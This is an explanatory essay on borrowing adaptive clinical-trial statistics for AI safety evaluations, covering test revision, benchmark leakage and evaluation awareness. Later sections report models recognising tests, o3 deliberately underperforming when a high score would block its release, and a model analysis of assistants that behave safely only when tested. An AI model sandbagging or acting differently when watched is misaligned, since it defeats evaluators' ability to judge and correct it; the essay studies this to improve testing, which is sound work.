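Suppose a drug does nothing, and its sponsor tests for an effect at the 5% level five times, adding a fifth of the patients each time. The chance of at least one significant result is about 14%, nearly three times the 5% the sponsor would be claiming. Five tests on separate groups of patients would give 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The sponsor's chance is lower because each test includes the data from earlier tests, so the results tend to agree.

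In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter significance level at every look at the data, chosen so that the chance of a false positive across the whole trial stays at 5%.

| Number of looks | False positives if each look uses 5% | Pocock's level for each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 1.1% |

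O'Brien and Fleming proposed another schedule two years later. It makes early stopping very hard and leaves most of the 5% for the end. With five looks, the levels are roughly 0.0005%, 0.13%, 0.8%, 2.3% and 4.1%. This suits drug regulators, because a trial that stops early has few patients and little follow-up, so it may miss side effects. For the same reason, E20 limits how early a sponsor should look at the data.

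Both schedules assume equally spaced looks. Lan and DeMets removed that restriction in 1983 with *error spending*. The plan contains a curve that gives the share of the 5% the trial may have used by the time any given fraction of the data is in. One common curve, modelled on Pocock's levels, has spent 3.1% by the halfway point, while one modelled on O'Brien and Fleming's has spent 0.6%. At each look, the statisticians work out the boundary from whatever the curve has newly released. A committee can then meet a month late without spoiling the trial, provided that the results didn't influence the date. (E-values, a newer measure of evidence, remove the need for a schedule.)

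The same reasoning applies to counts of harmful answers. Suppose an evaluator wants to rule out a harm rate of 1% or more and plans to run 299 prompts, passing the model if no answer is harmful. One answer is harmful, so the team runs another 174 prompts and finds no more. One harmful answer in 473 would have met the 5% level if the team had planned on 473 prompts from the start. But this team would also have passed the model if the first 299 answers had all been harmless. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing on the first 299 prompts and a further 2.6% chance of passing after the extension, so the total chance of false clearance is 7.6%.

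The team could have given itself a valid second chance by planning it before looking at the results. It would run 368 prompts and pass the model if no answer was harmful. If exactly one was, it would run 129 more and pass the model if none of those answers was harmful. Each route would pass an unsafe model about 2.5% of the time, for a total of 5%. Including the option to extend the test would add only 69 prompts to the first stage.

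### Redesigning the second half

Stopping rules let a trial end early, but a sponsor may want to continue with a different number of patients. Bauer and Köhne showed in 1994 how to do this with a *combination test*.

1. Analyse the first-stage patients alone and record the *p*-value, *p*₁.
2. Look at the results and redesign the second stage.
3. Analyse only the new patients and record the second *p*-value, *p*₂.
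4. Declare the drug effective if *p*₁ × *p*₂ is at most 0.0087.

The number 0.0087 comes from a short calculation. If the drug does nothing, *p*₁ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So is *p*₂, whatever happened in the first stage, because it comes from new patients. Call the cutoff *c*. If *p*₁ is at most *c*, the product will be small enough for any *p*₂, and this happens with probability *c*. Otherwise *p*₂ has to be at most *c*/*p*₁, which happens with probability *c*/*p*₁. Averaging over all values of *p*₁ gives a total false-positive rate of

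*c* + ∫ (*c*/*p*) d*p* (from *c* to 1) = *c*(1 − ln *c*).

This equals 5% when *c* is about 0.0087. The calculation doesn't depend on the redesign in step 2, because a useless drug has the same chance of producing a *p*₂ below any given value no matter how the sponsor changes the number of new patients.

| First-stage *p*-value | Second-stage *p*-value needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 |
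| 0.10 | 0.087 |
| 0.30 | 0.029 |
| 0.50 | 0.017 |

In a safety test, the *p*-value is the chance that a model exactly at the harm limit would do at least as well. Suppose the limit is 1% and a model gives no harmful answers to 200 prompts. Then *p*₁ is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.134, and *p*₂ has to be 0.065 or lower. That takes 273 more prompts from the same source with no harmful answers. The team uses 473 prompts in total, where a fixed test would have needed 299, but it could choose the size of the second batch after seeing the results of the first.

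This method needs care when the test itself is revised. A small product of the two *p*-values is evidence against the claim that the model is unsafe *in both stages*. If the second stage uses a different kind of prompt, the conclusion is only that the model's harm rate is below the limit on at least one of the two kinds. According to the table, a model that did very well on the old prompts, with a *p*₁ of 0.01, can pass with a *p*₂ as high as 0.87 on the new ones. It could give four harmful answers to 300 new prompts, a rate above the limit, and still pass. After a change in the kind of prompt, the grader or the model, the new stage has to be judged on its own results.

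Many trials combine the two stages with a weighted sum instead of a product, and E20 mentions fixing the weights in advance. If the sponsor pools all the patients in the ordinary way, enlarging the second stage gives it more weight, so the first-stage result affects its own weight. Regulators warn that a conventional analysis can more than double the false-positive rate when the trial's size depends on the interim effect.

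### When no formula fits

For complicated designs, sponsors estimate the error rate by simulation. They generate many imaginary trials in which the drug has no effect, apply the whole plan, including the planned changes, to each, and count how often the result would qualify as a success. E20 suggests that 100,000 or more repetitions may be necessary for each set of assumptions. The assumptions also have to cover the plausible range of what the sponsor doesn't know, such as how variable patients are or how many will drop out, and nobody can simulate every possibility.

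A safety team could treat its own revisions this way. For example, it might plan to reread only the answers that the grader flagged as harmful. Suppose past audits show that the grader catches two-thirds of harmful answers. If the review removes every false alarm, the corrected failure rate will average two-thirds of the true rate. To meet a 3% limit on the true rate, the corrected rate then has to be comfortably below 2%. If the grader might catch as few as half of harmful answers, that threshold drops to 1.5%. The review still misses harmful answers that the grader didn't flag, but because the team planned it, the pass mark can allow for them.

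### Estimates after a choice

A trial can control false positives and still give an inaccurate final estimate of a treatment's effect. If a sponsor continues with whichever treatment did best at the interim analysis, that treatment probably did well partly by chance, so its results will on average overstate its real effect. Early stopping causes a similar error, because trials stop when the data are extreme.

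Suppose a developer tests four versions of a model on 200 prompts each and keeps the one with the fewest harmful answers. If all four have a true harm rate of 5%, the winner's score will average about 3.5%. Testing the winner on 200 fresh prompts will give 5% on average, but pooling the two batches will give 4.2%. *ReSI*'s choice between two saved versions of its model is a small case of this problem. Choosing on one measure and reporting another doesn't avoid the problem if the two are related. E20 notes that in drug trials, selecting on an early sign that predicts the main outcome also inflates the estimate for that outcome.

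Statisticians can adjust such estimates for bias, but removing all of it is not always wise. The European drug industry's federation, EFPIA, discusses this in its submission to the European Medicines Agency, published in the EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026). When a two-stage trial stops early for success, the standard unbiased estimate includes no downward correction, even though one would expect luck to have helped the result. When the trial runs to the end and succeeds clearly, the downward correction can be far larger than the bias ever is. EFPIA prefers an older adjustment that leaves negligible bias and usually gives an estimate closer to the true value. For an AI developer who can generate new prompts, reporting the result on fresh items separately is simpler than either adjustment.

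### Who sees the interim results

E20 assigns the review of interim results to an *independent data monitoring committee*. Its members come from outside the company, have no conflict of interest and play no other part in the trial. A separate group of statisticians prepares its reports. The committee sends the sponsor a recommendation, such as to continue or to enrol 100 more patients, and the sponsor should normally be able to act on it without seeing the underlying figures. If the committee recommends stopping, it may share the main results so that the sponsor can decide.

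This secrecy keeps early results from changing how doctors and patients behave. If doctors hear that a drug looks weak after 200 patients, they may enrol fewer patients or different ones, and those already enrolled may drop out. A weak early result is often just noise, but reactions to it can still change the trial, and no analysis can correct for them because nobody knows exactly what they were.

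Even announcing a change can reveal the interim results. Statisticians usually set a trial's size in inverse proportion to the square of the effect they hope to detect. Suppose a sponsor planned for 400 patients because it expected a 10-point improvement, and the rule recalculates that number from the interim estimate. If the sponsor announces a new target of 625, anyone who knows the rule can work out that the estimate was 8 points. E20 suggests rules with only a few possible sizes, so that a wide range of results leads to the same announcement. The sponsor can also keep the exact rule in a confidential document, or tell hospitals only that enrolment will continue. Blum and Hardt's Ladder limits leaks in a similar way, by rounding the scores it returns.

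In AI testing, an outside institute could do the committee's job. It would hold the sealed test set, read the transcripts, decide whether the grader was at fault and tell the developer only the verdict. It would have to be careful about extensions, since telling the developer "we are running 500 more biology prompts" would suggest that the first result was close to the threshold.

Developers can fairly object that they have to see how a model fails in order to repair it, whereas a sponsor doesn't need interim results to improve a drug, because the drug won't change. Developers could follow E20's approach to *exploratory* trials, the early ones that help a company choose doses and patients. In these trials, the company may take part in interim decisions, and the plan may state general principles instead of exact rules, because a separate trial will usually follow to confirm the findings. Most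 rounds of testing during a model's development are exploratory in this sense. Staff can read every transcript and fix every grader, as long as the decision to release the model depends on a later round that they don't control.

### Changes that nobody planned

E20 covers only planned changes. It excludes any amendment that responds to unexpected interim results, even one that the independent committee proposes. Petavy and Rerhou Rantell (2025) make the same distinction between planned and unplanned modifications in *Moving towards harmonisation for (confirmatory) trials with an adaptive design*, a presentation on behalf of the group that drafted E20.

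The ICH guideline doesn't forbid unplanned changes just by leaving them out. The FDA's 2019 guidance has a separate section on them, and EFPIA asked the ICH to add one. But for the reason Gelman and Loken give, the methods described so far can't provide an error rate for an unplanned change.

Most of the documented revisions to AI safety tests would fall outside E20 for this reason. OpenAI published no rule for when it would reread a grader's verdicts, and Zhang and colleagues could not have planned to replace a set of photographs whose flaw they had not yet discovered. *ReSI* is a partial exception, because its switch to a harder attack followed a rule written into the procedure. By the standards of drug regulation, a score from an unplanned revision is exploratory. It may be good evidence that the model is safe, and better than the score it replaced, but nobody should attach a 5% error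 rate to it. To get one, the team has to write a plan for the revised suite and then test the model on fresh items.

E20 also leaves out changes based entirely on information from outside the trial. If another laboratory publishes a new jailbreak and an evaluator adds it to the suite, the evaluator's own results played no part in the decision, so the revision doesn't create the forking paths that a response to an unexpected bad score does. The evaluator should still be able to show when the outside information arrived and that it would have made the same change after a good score.

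Once a trial is over, the sponsor has to report when each interim analysis took place, what the committee decided, who had access to the data and whether anyone departed from the plan. Regulators also want to know whether the results differ between stages. AI developers could report results by stage with very little extra work. If a model fails on 4% of prompts before a revision and 0.5% after it, a combined figure of about 2% hides the eightfold drop.

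### The burden of justification

Drug companies mostly welcomed E20 but objected to how often they would have to defend an adaptive design. The European Medicines Agency received 22 comments. As Eglovitch (2026) reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, both EFPIA and a group of industry statisticians complained that an adaptive trial takes more effort to justify than an ordinary one. The statisticians objected, for example, to having to document simulations for standard, well-understood stopping rules.

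EFPIA argues that sponsors should have to justify ordinary trials as well as adaptive ones. A trial without interim looks may run to its end, placing a heavy burden on its patients, to show what was already clear halfway through. It may also be too small, because sponsors who must fix the number of patients in advance tend to choose a modest one, whereas the option to stop early lets them plan for more. The federation also says in its submission that regulators worry too much about approving useless drugs and too little about losing good ones.

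On one point, though, EFPIA wants E20 to be stricter. It objects to the repeated references to "anticipated" rules, which leave it unclear whether a trial has a real plan or only a range of options. Analyses that tolerate departures from the rule may also have to be so conservative that the trial loses the efficiency it was meant to gain. Petavy and Rerhou Rantell list a related question among those the officials found hard to agree on: whether to prefer simple designs that break a question into parts or to accept designs of any complexity.

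The draft accepts that a well-planned early stopping rule with an independent committee may add very little uncertainty. But it keeps the heavier burden for designs that change several things at once, and AI evaluators have good reason to do the same. A planned option to run more prompts can be justified with a paragraph of arithmetic, but a plan that lets the same team replace items, graders and thresholds in one round needs much more justification, because each freedom multiplies the ways an unsafe model can pass.

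EFPIA's complaint about ordinary trials applies to AI safety evaluations better than its complaint about paperwork does. Leaving a safety suite unchanged for two years is also a choice, and its owners ought to explain why it still measures the danger. Clinical trials have a stronger reason to make changes partway through, because adding patients takes months and exposes people to risk, so sponsors want to use every patient they already have. A developer can often write or buy new prompts in days, which makes it practical to finish one test, revise it and start again with new items. Studies in which people try to carry out dangerous tasks with a model's help are an exception, because they have most of the same burdens as a clinical trial.

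### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A clinical trial tests the same drug throughout, but an AI model usually changes between rounds, so earlier results describe an older version. Even when a trial drops one of two doses, the analysts don't count patients who took the dropped dose as evidence that the other one works. The methods for combining stages apply only while the model stays the same, so a developer who retrains it after the first stage can't use a combination test to carry over the first-stage result, however carefully the plan describes the retraining.

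Drug trials also randomise, so if hospitals improve their care halfway through, patients on the drug and patients on placebo benefit alike and the comparison remains valid. A safety test typically compares a new model with a fixed limit, or with the score that an older model got months before. E20 describes a problem with trials that shift patients towards the better treatment during the trial. If early patients are sicker than later ones and more likely to receive the placebo, the drug looks effective when it isn't. A comparison with last year's model is an extreme case, since the old model was tested entirely in the early period. OpenAI's shifting scores for GPT-5.2 Thinking on hateful content show how large such drift can be.

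Evaluators can fix much of this with a bridging run, in which they test the old model in the same week as the new one and use it as a control arm. One old model could serve as the control for many new ones, as in STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial that compared several treatments with a single control group. AI evaluators have an advantage over doctors because every model can answer every prompt, so they don't need to divide the prompts between models at random. But this comparison shows only whether the new model is safer than the old one. If the old model was unsafe, the new one can be safer and still be too dangerous to release.

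The third difference is that AI tests normally reuse the same prompts from round to round, whereas adaptive trials are simplest when each patient belongs to only one stage. In survival trials, some patients enrol before an interim analysis and die after it. If the committee has used other information about those patients to redesign the trial, the false-positive rate can rise even with the special tests. Regulators ask for extra precautions in such trials. A developer who wants the guarantees of an adaptive trial has to use new prompts in each stage or accept the much wider margins required by the theory of reused data.

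### Change plans for AI medical devices

A closer parallel is the FDA's rules for medical devices that contain AI, such as software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke. Manufacturers want to retrain their software as new data come in, but a significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new application. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device.

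The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, describes three parts of such a plan. The first lists the modifications the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol that sets out, for each modification, what data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications. A manufacturer that follows the plan can release the new version without another application. If the version fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover has to go through the ordinary process.

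Suppose the maker of the stroke software plans to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan might require the new version to catch at least 90% of strokes on scans from that machine and to do no worse than the current version on scans from the old ones. The company and the regulator agree on these requirements before the new version exists, so nobody has to argue later about what counts as good enough. The new version also has to pass on its own results, which avoids pooling evidence about two different products.

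Change control plans don't remove the problem of reusing test data. If the company tries ten retrained versions on the same 2,000 scans and releases the one that passes, the test's guarantee is weaker, even though the company judged every version by the criteria in the approved plan. The company would need fresh scans for the final check, or a correction like the one in REUSE.

A plan also depends on knowing what the product is for. Stroke software has one intended use, and a planned modification has to stay within it. A new general-purpose model may gain abilities that nobody listed, and its developer can't write acceptance tests for dangers it hasn't thought of. An AI developer could reasonably use a plan like this for limited updates, such as retraining a model to refuse a new kind of request or replacing the filter that screens its answers, but a model trained from scratch would need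 a full evaluation.

The plans for devices specify changes to the product but keep the tests fixed, and adaptive trials do the reverse. AI developers regularly change both the model and the test. A plan that permits this should require them to run the old model on the new test and the new model on the old test, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a better score came from a safer model or an easier test.

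## The view that a frozen test is the greater danger

Many people who build evaluations consider an unchanged suite the bigger risk because an AI test, unlike the main outcome of a drug trial (such as death within a year), can lose its meaning even if nobody changes it. If a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 prompts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its harm rate on such prompts is below about 0.1%. That remains true if attackers have since moved on to other kinds of prompt, or if the model behaved well only because it recognised a test, but the result is then little evidence of how the model behaves in use.

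### When every model passes

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) analysed results from six public safety tests. On one of them, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues, 67 of 77 models handled more than 95% of the items safely. Passing a test this saturated is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose 95% of acceptable models and 85% of dangerous ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.89, and someone who started at even odds would still give a model that passed a 47% chance of being dangerous.

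Saturation was also one of METR's reasons for enlarging its suite. Evaluators usually care most about the newest models, which an old test measures worst. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, found that each of the five benchmarks for which it had item-level data gave the least information about the strongest models in its range.

### SWE-bench Verified: leaked answers and faulty grading

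SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to do software engineering independently was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's safety policy, so a low score was reassuring.

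To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. By February 2026 progress seemed to be slowing, as the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole set. The most common fault was that the hidden tests required details the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

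The answers had also leaked. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem, and all three could reproduce some of the original material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from one fix. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and solution when given only its ID number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled from release notes a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description left out.

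Strict grading lowers scores and leaked answers raise them, so the total could no longer show what a model was able to do. If the 82 faulty problems were truly unsolvable, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%. Yet in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, one of the benchmark's creators put the best score at 93.9%. A model with that score must have solved at least 50 or so of the faulty problems. It may have remembered the answers or guessed the projects' conventions, or the auditors may have judged the problems too harshly.

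In a capability test, strict grading is more dangerous than leakage because it makes a model look less capable than it is. Leakage is more dangerous in a refusal test, where a model that has learned to refuse the published prompts may still answer new ones. Leakage also undermines the test's statistical guarantee.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's page on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed". Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

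Replacing a worn-out test once was evidently not enough. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. This audit also checked for lax grading, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while OpenAI's review with AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

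### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models questions about the transcripts, such as whether someone would use the answer or score it. Depending on the model, the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.50. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

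These figures measure what models can detect when asked. Li and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly, and want developers to report such scores beside their safety results.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines what models write in their reasoning without being asked. OpenAI uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, outside the scenario the task presents. It studied o3 during training meant only to make the model more capable. The share of alignment tests in which o3 said it suspected it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Earlier experiments had shown that this suspicion changed how often o3 misbehaved.

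Awareness can accompany good or bad behaviour. In one test, which pressures the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the end of capability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another, the model learns that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as blocking its release. Metagaming in that test rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour, which here means deliberately doing badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

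The model may have improved on the log test because it learned to behave well for good reasons, or because it stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI can't yet tell which. An evaluator who relied on voiced suspicion as a warning would see the same drop in it either way.

*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, gives an idea of how much awareness of being tested might distort a score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, the measured rate would fall from 39% to 36% if suspicion arose in a fifth of episodes, and to 27% if it arose in four-fifths. But suspicion may not be the cause. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, but still carried out the unsafe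 instruction.

### A model that plans around the test

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators should prepare for models that act as if they were planning to pass the test. The argument doesn't require models to be conscious or have real desires, since a car can cheat on an emissions test without either.

They imagine a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times, releases it if it writes no insecure code in those tests, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write insecure code once released. How much the company learns from the tests depends on what a misaligned assistant can tell about its situation. The third row of the table assumes, for illustration, that 1% of real uses contain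 a sign that could never appear in a test.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Insecure programs in 10,000 uses, if released |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't tell tests from use, but chooses its rate | 37% | 10 |
| Recognises 1% of real uses with certainty | 100% | 100 |
| Always tells tests from use | 100% | 10,000 |

The second row comes from a short calculation. If the assistant misbehaves with probability *p* each time, it passes with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ and then writes 10,000*p* insecure programs on average. The product is largest when *p* is 1/1,001. With 10,000 tests, the assistant's best rate would fall to about 0.01%. It would still pass 37% of the time but would write only one insecure program on average. More testing therefore limits the harm without making detection more likely.

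In the third row, the assistant does best by behaving perfectly until it sees a certain sign of real use. It never fails a test, so adding tests achieves nothing. The tables of how many prompts an evaluator needs don't help here, because they are valid only if a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. An old, public benchmark makes the problem worse, since a model may have read about it in training and can recognise it reliably.

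Kovařík and colleagues call these models basic illustrations and warn against treating their results as facts about the world. They also discuss two opposite objections. Some people would wait for stronger evidence that AI models scheme, but Kovařík and colleagues reply that scheming might go undetected and that solutions take time to develop. Others think a sufficiently capable AI model will always find some difference between a test and real use, so work on better tests creates false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues consider that far from settled. If those critics are right, revising a test at most delays the point at which a model can tell it from real use.

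### Rebuilding Petri

Anthropic has rebuilt Petri, an open-source safety test, because models could tell that they were being tested. Petri tests models in long, invented situations. Each starts from a *seed*, a short instruction describing the situation to create, such as a conflict between a professional duty and ethics. An *auditor* model acts out the situation with the model under test, playing the user and making up the results of any tools. Judge models then score the transcript. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

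Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two ways of making the situations more believable. The first is a realism classifier, a model that checks each message from the auditor before the tested model sees it. If a message looks implausible, the classifier sends it back to the auditor to rewrite. The second is rewriting the seeds. Staff added names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent, removed wording that implied nobody was watching, and moved opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation, among ordinary material.

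Some clues have to stay. For example, a test of whether a model will misuse sensitive information has to give it some, even if that looks suspicious. Anthropic tried to remove only avoidable clues, such as tools that return inconsistent results, and acknowledges that avoidable and necessary clues are sometimes hard to separate.

Anthropic tested the changes on ten models, using two auditors and three judges. For Claude models, the median relative drop in evaluation awareness was 47.3% with both changes, 21.7% with the new seeds alone and 37.2% with the classifier alone. A 47.3% drop would take a model from voicing suspicion in 40% of conversations to voicing it in about 21%. Staff had refined the seeds by watching how often models voiced suspicion, and Anthropic has no concrete evidence yet of how much unspoken awareness fell.

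Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggested that some had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it was now harder to notice. Anyone who saw only the new scores might have thought these models had become more restrained. Anthropic could look for another explanation because it had tested the same models with and without the changes.

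Greater realism doesn't always reveal worse behaviour. In a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. Judges comparing an audit with a real conversation then mistook the audit for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, where random guessing would give 50%. The models did not cheat on their tasks significantly more or less often. Researchers had to build the more realistic test to learn this useful fact.

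### Comparing scores across versions

The strongest objection to frequent revision is that it makes scores from different rounds incomparable. Suppose a suite has 60 easy prompts and 40 hard ones, and a model safely answers 95% of the easy prompts and 70% of the hard ones. Its score is 57 + 28, or 85%. The team finds that 20 hard prompts have leaked and replaces them with new ones, which happen to be easy. The unchanged model now scores 76 + 14, or 90%.

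Suppose the next model does equally well on easy prompts but handles only 60% of hard ones safely.

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 85% | 90% |
| New model | 81% | 88% |

Comparing each model's score at release suggests that safety improved from 85% to 88%, although the new model is less safe. A bridging run fills in the other two cells of the table, and the new model scores lower in each column. The developer could also compare the models on the 80 prompts that both versions of the test share, called *anchor items*. The old model answers 71 of these safely and the new one 69.

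Epoch AI did a bridging run in February 2026, after a major upgrade to the software, environments and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified. It retested key models, found that their scores had risen significantly, and removed older results from its default graph. Its public log gives each change a version number and records whether Epoch expects the change to affect scores. Retesting old models works well for a few versions, but over several years some become unavailable and rerunning the others gets expensive.

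*Item response theory*, a method from human testing, can connect versions even if few models have taken all of them. It puts models and items on one scale. The chance that a model at level θ handles an item safely is

σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the level at which a model has a 50% chance of handling it safely. Its discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply that chance rises around that level.

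If *a* is 1 and a model safely handles a share *p* of items of difficulty *b*, its level is *b* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A model that safely handles 70% of items of difficulty 0 has a level of 0.85. A model that safely handles 60% of items of difficulty 1 has a level of 1.41. The second model has a higher level despite its lower score because its items were harder.

To know how much harder they were, the evaluator still needs some models that answered both sets. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar formula to 179 models and 38 capability benchmarks, treating each benchmark as a single item. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairs, but these overlapped enough to place everything on one scale. Adding the same number to every level and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so they also had to choose a zero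 point, and they used the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande. The method is weakest for the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates how hard those are.

Safety is harder than ability to reduce to one number. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single trait explained 47% of the variation between models, while three traits (strictness in refusing, truthfulness and handling of harm in context) explained 77%. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. An evaluator who combined these traits into one safety level could raise or lower that level by changing the mix of items, so each trait needs its own anchors.

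The method can also reveal suspicious patterns, such as a model failing easy items but passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be especially cautious on only some items, and their check caught at least 80% of these cases when set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. The check can miss a model that is more cautious on every item, so an evaluator has to catch that by comparing the model's level with earlier estimates.

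Item response theory can't supply information that a saturated test never collected. Spagliardi and colleagues found that the 67 models with nearly perfect scores ranged from level 1.19 to level 6.06. But on a test of 1,000 items, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to 43 failures and one failure, so the ranking at the top depends on a small number of answers. The estimated difficulties of the items also depend on which models the researchers used. The method also requires the items to be independent once the model's level is taken into account, a condition that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes as problematic for some AI benchmarks. Prompts that vary one template are likely to violate it.

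Anchor items can leak as well. A new model that saw the anchors in training will do better on them than on the new items. The calculation then overestimates how hard the new items are and rates the model too highly. Running older models on the new items would expose the mistake. Outsiders can check for it only if they have the results for each item, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish them.

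### Good reasons and results already seen

Revising a test after seeing the results can bias the score, even when there is an excellent reason for the revision. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of a certain kind of request and fails 100 of 1,000 test prompts. Staff read those 100 prompts, correctly conclude that each is badly worded, and replace them with better ones. They don't read the other 900, which may be just as badly worded. The model fails 10 of the replacements. If its other answers stay the same, its score rises from 90% to 99%, although it still gives harmful answers to 10% of these requests.

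OpenAI chose problems for its audit of SWE-bench Verified in a similar way, picking those that o3 often failed. This doesn't risk false clearance in a test of ability, but the same procedure would make models look safer in a test of refusals.

Problems that models pass have faults too. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed solutions that the automatic grader had accepted, and they would have rejected many of them. A fair audit has to cover both passes and failures, either in full or through a random sample. A commenter on the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported checking every task in that benchmark and finding 15–24% of them unsolvable.

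Some reasons for revising a test don't depend on how safely a model behaved. Evaluators can decide in advance to retire prompts once they become public, or to rebuild a scenario if models recognise it too often. Anthropic came close to this when it refined Petri's seed instructions by checking whether models voiced suspicion that they were being tested, rather than whether they misbehaved. But staff read the transcripts, so they also saw how the models behaved. A rebuilt test gives the cleanest results on models that nobody ran on it during the rebuild.

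## Does reuse inflate results in practice?

The proofs about reused data show how much feedback could inflate a score. How much it does when people are only trying to build better models has to be measured, and the answer determines how much expense and secrecy are worth accepting to keep test items fresh. For years the evidence, mostly from tasks such as image recognition, suggested that reuse does almost no harm. Safety suites differ from those tests in several ways that make inflation more likely.

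### New copies of old tests

ImageNet, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, in which they sort tiny images into ten, were standard machine learning tests for most of the 2010s. By 2019 researchers had been tuning their programs on the same test images for nearly a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10 they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals. For ImageNet they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid workers to check them under the original instructions.

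Every program did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Their order hardly changed, however, and the pattern of losses was the opposite of what overfitting predicts. If researchers had been fitting their programs to quirks of the old images, the newest programs should have lost the most, because their makers had the most earlier results to learn from. In fact the best programs tended to lose the least. On ImageNet the two scores were related by

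new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so a program with 70% on the old test would get about 57.5% on the new one, and a program with 80% would get 68.6%. Ten extra points on the old images were worth eleven on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 they were worth seventeen.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They first chose photographs so that workers agreed on the category about as often as they had for the original ImageNet images, and programs scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. When they instead chose the photographs with the most agreement, programs scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. Both sets came from the same pool and had correct labels, but accuracy differed between them by about 14 points.

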